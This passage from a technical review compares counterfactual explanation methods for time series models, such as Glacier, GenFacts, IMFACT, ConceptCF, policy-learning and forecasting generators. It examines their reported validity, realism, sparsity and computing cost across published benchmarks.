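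Glacier can search either raw values or latent codes with the same loss, which allows a nearly controlled comparison of the two. Wang and colleagues trained the same type of neural network on 40 two-class UCR datasets and explained 50 test series from each. They searched the raw values, the codes of a convolutional autoencoder, and the codes of a recurrent one. The comparison is not fully controlled because the latent searches start from a reconstruction and the step size has a different effect in each space. The example command in the code repository uses a step size of 0.0001 for all three searches, which moves a raw value by about 0.0001 but changes a decoded series by an amount that depends on the decoder.

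Wang and colleagues report that Glacier beat shapelet-forest tweaking, a nearest-neighbour method and Native Guide on proximity and compactness, a measure of how little of the series changes. Its validity was similar to the best competitor's. Two of the three competitors explained their own classifiers, a shapelet forest and a nearest-neighbour model, so the classifiers may account for part of the difference. These main results cover Glacier as a whole and don't compare changing raw values with changing latent codes.

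A later, less controlled test compares a latent search with a raw-value search. *ConceptCF* (Jutte, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) applies both Glacier with an autoencoder (latent) and Wachter-style search (raw values) to the same convolutional classifiers. The distance below is the root mean squared change per time point. The outlier score is the increase in reconstruction error that Sub-SpaCE also penalises, and lower is better.

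| Dataset | Distance: Wachter | Distance: Glacier | Outlier score: Wachter | Outlier score: Glacier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MotionSenseHAR | 0.766 | 0.934 | 2.636 | 0.235 |
| CBF | 0.231 | 0.849 | 0.854 | 0.478 |
| Coffee | 0.018 | 0.118 | 0.973 | 0.777 |
| ECG200 | 0.068 | 0.516 | 0.913 | 0.524 |
| GunPoint | 0.044 | 0.309 | 0.673 | 0.317 |

Both methods changed every time point. Glacier moved the series 1.2 to 7.6 times as far but had the better outlier score on all five datasets. Jutte and colleagues acknowledge that this better score is partly due to using the same autoencoder to produce Glacier's series and to score them. They also disabled early stopping, which probably increased the distances. Glacier's average target probabilities were between 0.93 and 0.99, far beyond the boundary where LatentCF++ stops.

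Glacier was less reliable in the *IMFACT* experiments (Schlegel, Rakuschek and colleagues, 2026). It flipped every label on FaultDetectionA, a dataset of machine vibrations, but only 36 percent on FruitFlies, a set of wing-beat recordings. On FruitFlies, only 20 percent of its output values lay within the range of the target class. Schlegel and colleagues describe Glacier as a latent search, but their runs may have searched raw values instead, because Jutte and colleagues had to add an autoencoder to the same library's Glacier code.

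### Training the latent space for counterfactuals

An ordinary autoencoder learns only to rebuild series. Nothing in its training separates the classes in the latent space or preserves the details that the classifier uses. GenFacts, from Seifi and colleagues, adds both goals. It uses a variational autoencoder, whose encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each of the 40 numbers in the code, and trains it to minimise

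L = L_rec + 0.01 L_KL + L_cc + 0.5 L_con

L_rec is the squared reconstruction error, and L_KL keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. L_con pulls codes from the same class together and pushes those from different classes apart.

L_cc addresses the reconstruction problem by comparing the classifier's probabilities for the original and its reconstruction. If the original gets 0.9 and 0.1 but the reconstruction gets 0.6 and 0.4, this term is 0.55. It falls to its minimum of 0.33 when the probabilities match. Because L_cc compares only predictions, the decoder could in principle minimize it with adjustments too small for a viewer to notice.

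To explain an input, GenFacts averages the codes of its nearest neighbours in the target class and starts from there. It then minimises

−log p(x′) + 0.5 ‖x′ − x‖² + 0.001 ‖u‖²

where x′ = D(u). LatentCF++ moves away from the input until the label flips, whereas GenFacts starts in the target class and moves back towards the input. Seifi and colleagues first tried starting from the input's code, but that was slower and succeeded less often. The new starting point does much of the work. When they removed the first term, which rewards the target class, 81 percent of the outputs still had the target label.

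GenFacts needs gradient access, although Seifi and colleagues call it model-agnostic. Both its search and the L_cc term in training use gradients through the classifier.

They tested it on radar recordings of five hand gestures. The baselines included CFProto, a method for tables and images that pulls the search towards a typical example of the target class, and SPARCE, which aims for sparse changes to multichannel series.

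| Method | Validity | Distance | Plausible | Interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenFacts | 100% | 97.5 | 87.5% | 90.4% |
| Multi-SpaCE | 100% | 28.8 | 71.9% | 5.5% |
| CoMTE | 100% | 63.4 | 68.8% | 38.6% |
| TSEvo | 100% | 50.6 | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| SPARCE | 94.5% | 450.6 | 0% | 9.7% |
| CFProto | 52.5% | 1.8 | 0% | 2.1% |

The paper's reported improvement of 18.7 percent is GenFacts' lead over CoMTE in percentage points. Its lead over Multi-SpaCE, the strongest baseline on this measure, is 15.6 points. All the plausibility figures are multiples of 1/32, which suggests a sample of perhaps 32 gestures. If so, GenFacts beat Multi-SpaCE by five counterfactuals. Both the distance and the plausibility test used summary statistics of each series, so the distances are not comparable with those from other papers.

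The last column comes from a human study. Seifi and colleagues recorded diagonal swipes, such as a swipe up and to the right by someone who meant to swipe right. Five evaluators then judged whether each counterfactual clearly corrected the movement and showed how to adjust it. Multi-SpaCE did almost as badly as TSEvo, although most of its outputs had passed the outlier detector used to test plausibility.

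The question favors GenFacts because its search starts from typical target gestures and so tends to produce a clean one. An unedited recording of a right swipe might have scored just as well, but the study did not include one. The evaluators also judged whether they could see how to correct a gesture, which is possible without understanding why the classifier made its mistake. The paper does not report how many counterfactuals each person rated or how often the evaluators agreed.

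*Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Structure for Time Series Classification* (Yamaguchi, Kaji and colleagues, 2026) presents CELT, which combines a trained latent space with local edits. CELT arranges the latent space so that codes from the desired class form clusters and all other codes lie farther away. It also ties the codes to segments of the series, so changing part of a code changes only a limited stretch of time. To explain an input, CELT uses the clusters to guide its edits and changes as few segments as possible.

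The clusters give the search a direction where the classifier's output is flat, so CELT also works with non-differentiable models such as forests. It can also explain one-class models, which learn what normal series look like and flag everything else. This design could reduce the main drawback of latent search, its tendency to change the whole series. Yamaguchi and colleagues report that CELT was effective on UCR datasets.

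LASTS adds a map of the important time points to its shapelet rules. Its paper, *Understanding Any Time Series Classifier with a Subsequence-based Explainer*, assumes access only to the predicted class, so label-only access seems to be enough, as it is for the policy network in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*.

CounTS, from *Self-Interpretable Time Series Prediction with Counterfactual Explanations* (Yan and Wang, 2023), explains only its own predictions, so it has to replace the existing classifier.

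### Swapping oscillations with IMFACT

The numbers in a latent code rarely mean anything to a user. An engineer who monitors a motor thinks in terms of slow rotation, fast vibration and drift. IMFACT edits components of this kind, which it obtains by empirical mode decomposition:

x(t) = c₁(t) + c₂(t) + … + c_K(t) + r(t)

The c terms are oscillations, ordered from fastest to slowest, and r is the remaining trend. To extract an oscillation, the algorithm draws one smooth curve through the local peaks and another through the local troughs, then subtracts the average of the two curves. It repeats this until the result oscillates around zero. It then subtracts that oscillation from the series and extracts the next one from what remains.

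IMFACT decomposes both the input and its nearest unlike neighbour into oscillations. It replaces one of the input's oscillations with the neighbour's oscillation of the same rank, adds the components back together, and repeats with another oscillation until the label flips. If one series has fewer oscillations, zeros replace the missing ones. The search needs only labels from the classifier.

IMFACT always keeps the input's trend, so the classifier may still assign the modified series to the original class even after IMFACT replaces every oscillation with the neighbour's. IMFACT then reports a failure, whereas Native Guide can use the complete neighbour as a last resort.

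The user also chooses the order of replacement. The recommended order starts with the oscillations whose frequency content differs most between the two series. By default, IMFACT takes the replacement oscillations in turn from three neighbours instead of one, so the result can mix up to four recordings.

Schlegel and colleagues compared IMFACT with three other methods on 50 test series from each of two datasets:

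| Dataset | Method | Validity | L2 | Time points changed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaultDetectionA | IMFACT | 100% | 18.9 | 100% | 0.4 |
| FaultDetectionA | Glacier | 100% | 8.8 | 100% | 1.3 |
| FaultDetectionA | Native Guide | 100% | 20.8 | 59% | 7.2 |
| FaultDetectionA | Wachter | 58% | 14.8 | 100% | 11.8 |
| FruitFlies | IMFACT | 100% | 0.92 | 100% | 0.2 |
| FruitFlies | Glacier | 36% | 3.55 | 100% | 19.6 |
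| FruitFlies | Native Guide | 100% | 0.87 | 55% | 111.9 |
| FruitFlies | Wachter | 30% | 1.07 | 100% | 0.1 |

Schlegel and colleagues found IMFACT reliable and fast on both datasets. Its exact speed advantage is uncertain, because Native Guide took about 43 times as long on FruitFlies in one run and 468 times as long in another. Native Guide's counterfactuals on FruitFlies were slightly closer to the input and left nearly half of the time points unchanged.

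On FaultDetectionA, IMFACT was the worst of the four methods at preserving the input's autocorrelation, which measures how strongly values depend on earlier ones. This may not be a flaw, since healthy and damaged machines vibrate differently, and a method that swaps vibrations should change the autocorrelation. Preservation of autocorrelation is therefore a poor test of realism for IMFACT.

The paper is inconsistent. The abstract praises an order based on differences in variance, but in the results it was the slowest and produced the largest changes. The conclusion says another order failed completely on FaultDetectionA, but the results section reports full success for all 38 configurations. The paper also reports 61 to 103 iterations for most orders, but a series of 5,000 points usually has only about a dozen oscillations. The code probably does something more gradual than the one-by-one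 replacement the paper describes.

Combining oscillations from different recordings also raises the problem that CoMTE has with channels. A damaged bearing may produce a burst of fast vibration at the same point in every rotation. If the fast vibration comes from another machine's recording, the bursts can fall at the wrong point in the slow oscillation. The third oscillation in one series also may not have the same physical cause as the third in another, which Schlegel and colleagues list as a limitation. So far, IMFACT handles only single-channel series.

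### Editing named properties with ConceptCF

ConceptCF changes properties that a user could describe in words. Its most readable version splits a series into six parts:

x = trend · t + bias + scale · (low + var · high)

The trend, bias and scale are single numbers for the slope, the average level and the size of the fluctuations. The other three are sequences that describe the slow fluctuations, the fast ones, and the strength of the fast ones at each moment. Because the formula rebuilds the original exactly, ConceptCF avoids the reconstruction error of an autoencoder. Two other versions use frequency bands, as TSEvo's frequency mutation does, or wavelets, which are short waves that capture both frequency and timing.

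Jutte and colleagues search for the changes with a genetic algorithm, filling the first generation with the nearest unlike neighbour and altered copies of it. Some mutations add noise to a single number, within the range seen in the training data. Other mutations replace an entire sequence with a similar one from another training series, because noise on individual points would turn a slow fluctuation into a fast one. Occasionally, a mutation restores a part to its original state, which keeps the number of changes low.

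ConceptCF needs score access because its fitness function uses the target probability. The function also favours a small distance, few changed parts and a low outlier score, and it heavily penalises candidates that keep the original label. With 50 candidates and up to 100 generations, a search takes at most about 5,000 queries. The first generation includes the neighbour, and the two best candidates always survive, so the result is valid whenever the neighbour is, as with Multi-SpaCE.

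In the paper's main example, a classifier labels a phone's acceleration as "walk", and the target is "sit". The counterfactual reduces the signal's scale and shifts its bias. This makes sense because a seated person moves less and the phone probably lies at a different angle. The baselines also flatten the curve, but the shift in bias is harder to see in their plots.

Changes with such simple descriptions can be larger than necessary. In the four-point classifier, raising every point of (0, 0, 1, 0) by 1.5 reaches the boundary, and "the level would have to be 1.5 higher" is easy to understand. But this change has an L2 distance of 3, compared with 1.22 for the smallest change that reaches the boundary.

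Jutte and colleagues tested ConceptCF on five single-channel datasets, with up to 100 test series each. All its counterfactuals were valid. Wachter-style search produced counterfactuals closer to the input on four datasets, but ConceptCF's were much closer on the acceleration data, with a distance of 0.19 against 0.77. ConceptCF's outlier scores ranked second overall, behind Glacier's. The paper's formula for that score appears to contain the same misprint as Sub-SpaCE's.

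They argue that the design makes the explanations interpretable, but they did not test whether people understand them better. This argument is convincing for changes in the level and the scale, but less so for a change in the strength of the fast fluctuations.

ConceptCF typically changed one or two of the six parts and shared the top rank for sparsity with TSEvo. However, the paper counts changed parts for ConceptCF, changed segments for Native Guide and Sub-SpaCE, and changed time points for the rest. If ConceptCF and Wachter-style search both returned the input with every value raised by 1.5, ConceptCF would score 0.17 and Wachter-style search 1.0.

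## Training a generator once instead of searching for every input

A search starts from scratch for each series, without reusing information about the classifier from earlier ones. A generator is a network trained in advance to output counterfactuals directly, so nearly all of its computation happens before the first explanation.

### A policy that learns from labels

*Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning* trains a generator with label-only access. It closely follows a method that Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, developed for tables and images. An autoencoder, trained beforehand, compresses each series x into a code u of 8 to 64 numbers. Each of the 50,000 training steps then works as follows:

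1. Pick a training series and a target class y′, get the series' current label y from the classifier, and encode the series.
2. Give u, y and y′ to the actor, a small network that proposes a new code u′.
3. Add random noise to u′, so that training also covers codes the actor would not have chosen.
4. Decode the noisy code into a series and send it to the classifier. The reward R is 1 if the classifier returns the target class and 0 otherwise.
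5. Store the attempt and its reward in a replay buffer.

At regular intervals, the method draws a random batch of stored attempts and updates two networks. The first is the critic Q, which learns to predict the reward by minimising

L_critic = mean of (Q(u, y, y′, u′) − R)²

The second is the actor, which proposes fresh codes for the same inputs and minimises

L_actor = mean of [ −Q(u, y, y′, u′) + λ (0.5 ‖x′ − x‖₁ + ‖x′ − x‖₂²) ]

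where x′ is the decoded series and λ = 1. The gradient of the first term runs from the critic's output back to u′ and on to the actor's weights. The gradient of the distance term runs through the decoder. Neither passes through the classifier.

In the earlier blend with a neighbour, the label flipped once the neighbour's weight v reached 0.6. The classifier returns the same label for v = 0.49, 0.5 and 0.51, so its labels give the actor no slope to follow there, but the critic can provide one. Suppose the critic fits the rewards on either side of 0.6 with the smooth curve σ(10(v − 0.6)). At v = 0.5 it predicts a reward of 0.27 and has a slope of about 2, so the actor's next update raises v.

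The paper describes Q as an estimate of the expected reward. But with a fixed decoder and classifier, a given code always gets the same reward, either 0 or 1, so a perfect critic would provide no useful gradient. The method works because a network trained on a limited number of attempts smooths the jump from 0 to 1 into a slope. Where there were few attempts, that slope may point in the wrong direction.

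The distance term looks too large as printed. In the four-point example, the smallest change that reaches the boundary is (0.5, 1, −0.5, 0). Its L1 distance of 2 and squared L2 distance of 1.5 give a distance term of 2.5. The reward is at most 1, so the actor scores higher by leaving the label unchanged. Averaging over the four time points lowers the distance term to 0.63, and the high validity in the experiments suggests that the code does this.

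### The test on 13 datasets

The paper compares the policy with Wachter-style search, TimeX, Info-CELS and the latent version of Glacier on 13 two-class UCR datasets. The policy's validity had a mean and median of 0.95 and was mostly between 0.8 and 1. TimeX and Info-CELS often came close to 1 but fell below 0.7 on some datasets, and Glacier dropped to 0 on some. The policy was therefore more consistent, although a search did at least as well on many individual datasets.

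Its outlier scores were low with all three detectors, averaging about 0.15 with the isolation forest and close to 0 with the local outlier factor and the one-class support vector machine. Its total changes were larger than those of Wachter-style search, TimeX and Info-CELS in both L1 and L2, as is usual when a method edits latent codes. Its largest change at any single point was similar to that of TimeX and Info-CELS.

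A decoder that builds every series from at most 64 numbers can be expected to produce low outlier scores. A policy that returned nearly the same typical series for every input would also score well on validity and realism, and it would change the inputs a lot. The distance penalty discourages this, but the experiment did not measure how much the counterfactuals differ from one another or include a typical target-class series as a baseline. In the GunPoint plots, the policy's counterfactuals preserve the rise and fall of the hand movement better than the baselines' do, but they have some irregular distortions, which the paper attributes partly to the autoencoder.

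Several of the baselines use gradients, so the classifier in this test was presumably a neural network. The evidence that a critic can work with forests comes from tabular data. Samoilescu and colleagues trained their version on five kinds of classifier, including random forests and boosted trees, and its average validity ranged from 87 to 99 percent across five datasets.

When an ablation removed the replay buffer, validity ranged from 0.5 to 0.99 across the datasets, compared with 0.8 to 1 with the buffer, although the median was slightly higher without it. The distances hardly changed. The clearest effect was lower realism, as the valid counterfactuals had higher and more variable outlier scores without the buffer. One plausible reason is that replaying old attempts keeps training the critic on regions that the actor no longer visits.

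### Generators trained with gradients

With gradient access, a generator's loss can include the classifier's output directly, so it needs no critic. In *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) trained such a generator on 4,500 heartbeats from a single patient, as part of a generative adversarial network, in which a second network learns to tell generated series from real ones. On 500 other heartbeats, its average L1 change was 0.57, compared with 0.45 for the per-input search CFProto. But the generated heartbeats were closer to real ones of the target class, while CFProto's counterfactuals stayed near the original class and often resembled adversarial perturbations.

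TimeX++, which is unrelated to the TimeX baseline above, restricts where the generator may make changes. In *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) train one network to output a mask M and another to output the changes E. The counterfactual is x′ = x + M ⊙ E, where ⊙ multiplies the two value by value. On an ECG dataset, TimeX++ changed only 8 percent of the values, but its validity was 0.85. CoMTE reached 1.00 by replacing the dataset's only channel, which means replacing the whole series.

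### ConTex, a generator for forecasters

*ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to forecasting. Forecasting has no target class, so the user sets a lower and an upper limit for each future time step. ConTex then changes the past values so that the forecast falls within these limits.

One part of the network reads the input series. Another reads the current forecast and the band's centre, width and slope, and uses them to adjust the features from the first part. Two outputs follow for each time point: a relevance mₜ between 0 and 1, and a signed strength sₜ. The counterfactual is

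x′ₜ = xₜ + mₜ sₜ

With m = 0.9 and s = −2, for example, the value falls by 1.8. A plot of m shows the user where changes matter for reaching this target.

The loss has four terms. The first two use δₜ = (ŷₜ − μₜ)/wₜ, where ŷₜ is the forecast, μₜ is the centre of the band and wₜ is half its width, so δₜ lies between −1 and 1 whenever the forecast is inside the band. The first term averages |δₜ|. The second averages σ(κ(|δₜ| − 1)), a smooth count of the steps outside the band, where κ sets how sharp the count is. The third penalises the L1 size of the change, and the fourth penalises masks that are spread out or whose values are not close to 0 or 1.

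Voets and colleagues call ConTex model-agnostic but do not say what access its training needs. The first two loss terms depend on the frozen forecaster's output, and the Adam optimiser minimises them using gradients, so training needs gradient access to the forecaster. After training, ConTex needs only the current forecast from the forecaster.

The experiments combined four forecasters with four single-channel datasets. Validity here means the share of forecast steps inside the band, which is more lenient than requiring the whole forecast to fit. ConTex had higher validity in all 16 combinations than ForecastCF, the gradient search from *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting* (2023). On NN5, a noisy set of daily series, with the forecaster N-HiTS, ConTex scored 97 percent and ForecastCF 52 percent. ConTex changed the series about four times as much, but ForecastCF's smaller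 changes are of little use when almost half of the forecast misses the band.

Retrieving a recorded series whose forecast fits the band was a stronger baseline. It averaged 89 percent, compared with 91 for ConTex, and did clearly better than ConTex in five of the 16 combinations. ConTex's advantage is sparsity. Outside the smooth M4 dataset, it left 25 to 77 percent of the time points unchanged, while retrieval left at most 13 percent.

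Splitting each change into relevance and strength also mainly improves sparsity. Removing the split raised validity on the NN5 dataset from 97 to almost 100 percent but lowered the share of unchanged points from 45 to 34 percent. On the Tourism dataset, it lowered both.

### How many explanations pay for the training

Let K be the cost of training, s the cost of one search, and g the cost of one generated explanation. N explanations cost Ns by search and K + Ng with a generator. The two are equal at

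N = K / (s − g)

The policy's 50,000 training steps each send one candidate to the classifier. An explanation then takes two queries, one for the current label and one to check the result. Against an assumed search of 10,000 queries per input, the break-even is 50,000 / 9,998, or almost exactly five explanations. Cheaper searches change the picture:

| Queries per search | Break-even, one candidate per step | Break-even, 100 candidates per step |
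|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 500 |
| 150, the most a growing window needs on GunPoint | 338 | about 34,000 |
| 7, as in the bisection example | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

The last column matters because Samoilescu and colleagues process a batch of inputs at every training step. The policy paper's algorithm is written for one candidate per step, but its software may also use batches.

Neither these counts nor the policy paper's run times include training the autoencoder, although the researchers trained autoencoders with four code lengths for each dataset and kept the most accurate. Even with that training left out, the searches finished sooner than the policy on small datasets such as Coffee, with 28 test series. Total run times were comparable on medium-sized datasets, and the policy had the lowest total on the largest ones, including FordA, Wafer and FreezerRegularTrain, with 1,320 to 2,850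 test series.

Training ConTex on NN5 with N-HiTS took 3,075 seconds, and each explanation then took 0.007 seconds. ForecastCF averaged between 16 and 108 seconds per input, depending on the target. ConTex therefore takes less total time from 29 explanations onward for the targets where ForecastCF was slowest, and from 194 for those where it was fastest. Including the 1,248 seconds of validation during training raises these numbers to 40 and 273. Voets and colleagues report that ConTex reduced total computation by a factor of 12 to 36, but that factor depends on how many explanations the experiment required, and ConTex would have been slower for only ten.

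A generator can take much longer to save time when the alternative is a fast search. Zheng and colleagues report that TimeX++ takes at least 3 to 15 minutes to train for each split of the data. On their Epilepsy dataset, CoMTE's run time for a whole test split was 23, presumably in seconds, so it could explain between 8 and 39 test splits before TimeX++ had finished training. M-CELS took 1,887 for the same split, so TimeX++ would overtake it before it had finished that split.

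### What a trained generator gives up

A generator with a validity of 0.95 fails on about one input in 20, and running it again on the same input gives the same failure. A search can continue with more queries, and some searches can fall back on the complete neighbour. The obvious remedy is to check each generated series and run a search only when it has the wrong label. If a share q of the inputs needs this, the break-even becomes

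N = K / ((1 − q)s − g)

With q = 0.05 and the 10,000-query search, it rises only from 5.0 to 5.3. The real increase may be larger, because inputs on which the generator fails may also need longer searches. The generator probably fails most often on unusual series, which resemble little in the training data and are often the ones people want explained.

Training a generator also fixes choices that a search leaves open. In *Counterfactual Explanation for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting with Exogenous Variables*, Kinjo (2025) searches separately for each input and changes outside influences such as advertising. The user can rule out changes to the weather, restrict changes to recent months, or penalize some changes more heavily, all without retraining. A generator can offer such options only if its training included them. Samoilescu and colleagues did this for tabular data by adding randomly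 chosen limits on each feature to the actor's input.

Voets and colleagues see the shared strategy as an advantage, because separate searches can propose inconsistent changes for similar inputs. But a generator may learn one standard edit that works for most inputs and hides what is particular to each one. Van Looveren and colleagues found this in a rival generator for photographs, which added a similar smile to every face. CELT, from Yamaguchi and colleagues, compromises by training its latent space once but still editing each series separately.

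When the classifier changes, the rewards used to train the policy are out of date. The autoencoder can be reused because it learned only from the series, and relabelling the stored attempts would take one query each. The actor and critic still need retraining, and the break-even count starts again. A hospital that updates its classifier every week and explains three alarms between updates would not reach even the lowest break-even count in the table.

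## What comparative tests show about realism, sparsity and cost

Most results come from papers that introduce a method and test it against a few older ones, each with its own data, classifiers and settings. *Counterfactual explanation bake-off*, by Li, Bahri, Boubrahimi and Hamdi (2026), instead reviews and tests existing methods for single-channel series. It groups them by underlying principle and compares their validity, proximity, sparsity and realism on a range of datasets. No current method achieved all four. The same researchers developed CELS, AB-CF and SG-CF, so they had no obvious reason to want a negative result.

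The bake-off's case studies show that a counterfactual can change the label and still look unnatural. This happens when the neighbour used to guide the edit is badly aligned with the input, or when an optimiser distorts the series.

Part of the conflict between realism and closeness to the input may come from the data. If two classes overlap, a realistic counterfactual can be very close to the input. If a wide gap separates them, the decision boundary runs through a region where no real series occur, so the closest counterfactual is unrealistic whichever method finds it.

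### The earlier benchmark of six methods

In 2024, Kan and colleagues compared Native Guide, CoMTE, SETS, TSEvo, Wachter-style search and the unedited nearest unlike neighbour. They used 20 single-channel datasets, on which they did not run CoMTE, and 10 multichannel datasets, on which they did not run Native Guide. The three classifiers were a fully convolutional network (FCN); InceptionTime, a convolutional network with filters of several lengths; and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no convolutions.

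They raised λ in the Wachter loss from its default of 0.1 to 10 because the search rarely flipped a label otherwise. For the four-point classifier, λ had to exceed 5.8. They explained at most 160 test series per dataset because Wachter-style search and TSEvo usually took at least several minutes per counterfactual. They counted a method as timed out if it took over an hour on ten series in a row.

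Kan and colleagues report most results as average ranks. On the single-channel datasets, the order was roughly as follows:

| Measure | Better methods | Worse methods |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | neighbour, Native Guide and TSEvo (always valid) | Wachter, SETS |
| L1 and L2 distance | Wachter, Native Guide | SETS, neighbour |
| Visible points changed | Wachter, closely followed by TSEvo | SETS |
| Number of segments | Native Guide, neighbour | TSEvo, Wachter |
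| Label independent of invisible changes | neighbour, SETS | Wachter, TSEvo |
| Realism | neighbour, Native Guide | TSEvo |
| Generation time | neighbour, Native Guide | Wachter, TSEvo |

A rank does not show how large the gap to the next method is. The sparsity result also depends on the threshold above which a change counts as visible. If every changed value were counted, Wachter-style search would probably come last.

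SETS often failed because it had no shapelets left to use. It discards shapelets that occur in several classes. On the Computers dataset, for example, this left some classes with none, so every attempt to reach those classes failed.

On the multichannel datasets, SETS ranked first on L1, L2 and sparsity. Kan and colleagues suspect this is because it could make only limited changes there and produced few valid counterfactuals. CoMTE's counterfactuals were always valid and did well on realism and the number of segments, but they made large changes to the input.

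Their example from Chinatown, a dataset of hourly pedestrian counts, illustrates the differences. The classifier separates weekends from weekdays. For one day, Native Guide replaced the counts from midnight to four in the morning, which shows that more people are out at night on weekends. SETS inserted a falling curve between one and ten in the morning, which shows a similar pattern. TSEvo changed the night counts and everything from noon until late evening. Wachter-style search added a sudden jump at seven in the evening, higher than any count at that hour in the training data.

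### How the classifier changes the ranking

The methods ranked in a fairly similar order on L1, L2, sparsity and generation time for all three classifiers, but not on validity, L∞ and realism. Wachter-style search reached its limit of 500 iterations less often with the two convolutional networks than with the MLP. Its realism ranked just behind Native Guide's with the FCN but was worse with the other two classifiers. SETS had poor realism with the FCN and relatively good realism with the other two.

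With the MLP, the unedited neighbour had the smallest L∞ distance, so the other methods tended to change some single point by more than replacing the whole series did. Native Guide was not in that comparison because it uses class activation maps, which an MLP does not have.

The choice of classifier made less difference on multichannel data. Still, many papers test only one network, and a different network could have changed which method they ranked as most realistic.

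### Running times

For the FCN, Kan and colleagues also give the average number of seconds per counterfactual. These are six of the 13 multichannel datasets they timed:

| Dataset | Values per series | Neighbour | SETS | CoMTE | TSEvo | Wachter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libras | 90 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 5 | 98 | 4 |
| UWaveGestureLibrary | 945 | 0.0 | 3 | 5 | 118 | 1,171 |
| NATOPS | 1,224 | 0.0 | timed out | 9 | 147 | 595 |
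| Cricket | 7,182 | 0.0 | 28 | 11 | 357 | timed out |
| Heartbeat | 24,705 | 0.2 | timed out | 23 | 1,009 | timed out |
| EigenWorms | over 100,000 | 0.3 | 128 | 69 | timed out | timed out |

TSEvo took 10 to 44 times as long as CoMTE on the 12 datasets where both finished, which is consistent with the factor of 25 in the CONFETTI experiments. But its running time grows more slowly than the input. Heartbeat has 275 times as many values as Libras, and TSEvo took only ten times as long on Heartbeat.

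SETS has trouble with many channels because it may have to try combinations of them, and the 24 channels of NATOPS have almost 17 million possible combinations. The main rankings exclude NATOPS, Heartbeat and EigenWorms, where at least one of the remaining methods timed out, so the rankings cover the easier datasets.

The last column is probably the most misleading. Wachter-style search took 300 times as long on UWaveGestureLibrary as on Libras, which has about a tenth as many values. The time needed for backward passes should not grow this much. Kan and colleagues took their code for this method from Delaney and colleagues, whose published experiments used Nelder–Mead, a search method that doesn't use gradients. In the IMFACT experiments, another implementation took 0.1 and 11.8 seconds on series of about 5,000 values. The slow times in this benchmark are therefore weak evidence about how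 long a search with gradient access takes.

### Whether a counterfactual works on a second network

Two networks can be equally accurate and still respond to different features. To see how much this matters, Kan and colleagues trained a second FCN from new random weights and gave it the counterfactuals made for the first. They used four two-class datasets on which both networks were more than 90 percent accurate. The table shows the percentage of valid counterfactuals that also received the target label from the second network:

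| Method | GunPoint | PowerCons | Strawberry | Wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| SETS | 88 | 67 | 64 | 100 |
| Native Guide | 82 | 57 | 71 | 87 |
| TSEvo | 58 | 24 | 47 | 80 |
| Wachter | 56 | 7 | 31 | 68 |

SETS would perform worse in use than these results suggest. Counting its failures on the first network lowers its figures to 72, 26, 54 and 55 percent.

A low figure is not necessarily a fault, because a counterfactual is supposed to explain one particular classifier. If that classifier relies on an accidental feature of its training data, a faithful explanation may fail on another classifier. Kan and colleagues recommend Wachter-style search and TSEvo for finding such features, but only on small inputs. For explanations that people can interpret, they suggest Native Guide on single-channel data and CoMTE on multichannel data.

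But the low figures matter if the hospital plans to retrain its ECG classifier. On PowerCons, a dataset of household electricity use, 93 percent of the valid counterfactuals from Wachter-style search would have stopped working after a retraining that changed only the random starting weights.

### Ratings by family

In 2026, Schlegel and Seidl rated their six families of methods qualitatively, using published results and their own judgement. The ratings are not based on a common experiment.

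| Family | Validity | Temporal coherence | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation-based | high | low to medium | low | low to medium | low |
| Evolutionary | high | high | high | medium to high | high |
| Instance-based | medium to high | high | medium to high | high | medium |
| Latent space | high | high | medium | high | medium to high |
| Segment-based | medium to high | very high | high | high | medium |
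| Hybrid | high | high | high | high | medium to high |

Several of these ratings don't match the benchmark results well. Evolutionary methods are rated "high" for temporal coherence, but TSEvo scattered its changes over many segments and had poor realism with every classifier. Sub-SpaCE and Multi-SpaCE, which penalise extra segments, probably fit that rating better. The optimisation family includes both Wachter-style search and CoMTE, which are too different to share a single realism rating.

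Schlegel and Seidl also report from their own experiments that evolutionary methods changed as little as 10 percent of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change over 70 percent of the time points, though only by very small amounts. They do not break these figures down by dataset or method. In Höllig's tests, however, the evolutionary method TSEvo changed up to 85 percent of the values. The difference between the two approaches can also disappear if only visible changes are counted, as it did in the benchmark by Kan and colleagues.

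The survey's software library, Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series (CFTS), could provide better evidence for such claims. It is written for the machine learning framework PyTorch and contains 23 of the survey's 26 methods, all except LASTS, CounTS and CFWoT. A shared evaluator scores all 23 on validity, proximity, sparsity, realism, diversity and stability, where stability means robustness to small disturbances of the input.

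The distance measures include DTW and the Fréchet distance, which matches points on two curves in time order to minimize the largest gap between matched points. The realism measures compare a counterfactual's autocorrelation and frequency content with those of the original series or real data, so they could catch some distortions that an outlier detector misses.

Shared code removes many differences between experiments, but someone still has to check a library's versions against the original methods, as tscf-eval's LatentCF++ shows.

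### Whether realism scores agree

Kan and colleagues computed their realism measure against training series of any class and then against those of the target class only, and got similar rankings. This agreement is weak evidence that the measure is reliable, because both versions use the classifier's last layer, which tends to group series by predicted class. The training series nearest to a valid counterfactual will therefore mostly belong to the target class, so both versions use nearly the same neighbours.

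Measuring realism in the classifier's own representation also makes it harder to compare results across classifiers. SETS draws on the same shapelets for every network, but its realism rank still changed from one network to another. Kan and colleagues suggest that the networks capture different features. If so, part of the change comes from how realism is measured and not from the counterfactuals.

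The number of counterfactuals flagged as unrealistic varies widely between outlier detectors, but different detectors more often rank two methods the same way. In the experiments described earlier, they nearly always rated Native Guide as more realistic than Wachter-style search and never rated CELS as more realistic than Info-CELS.

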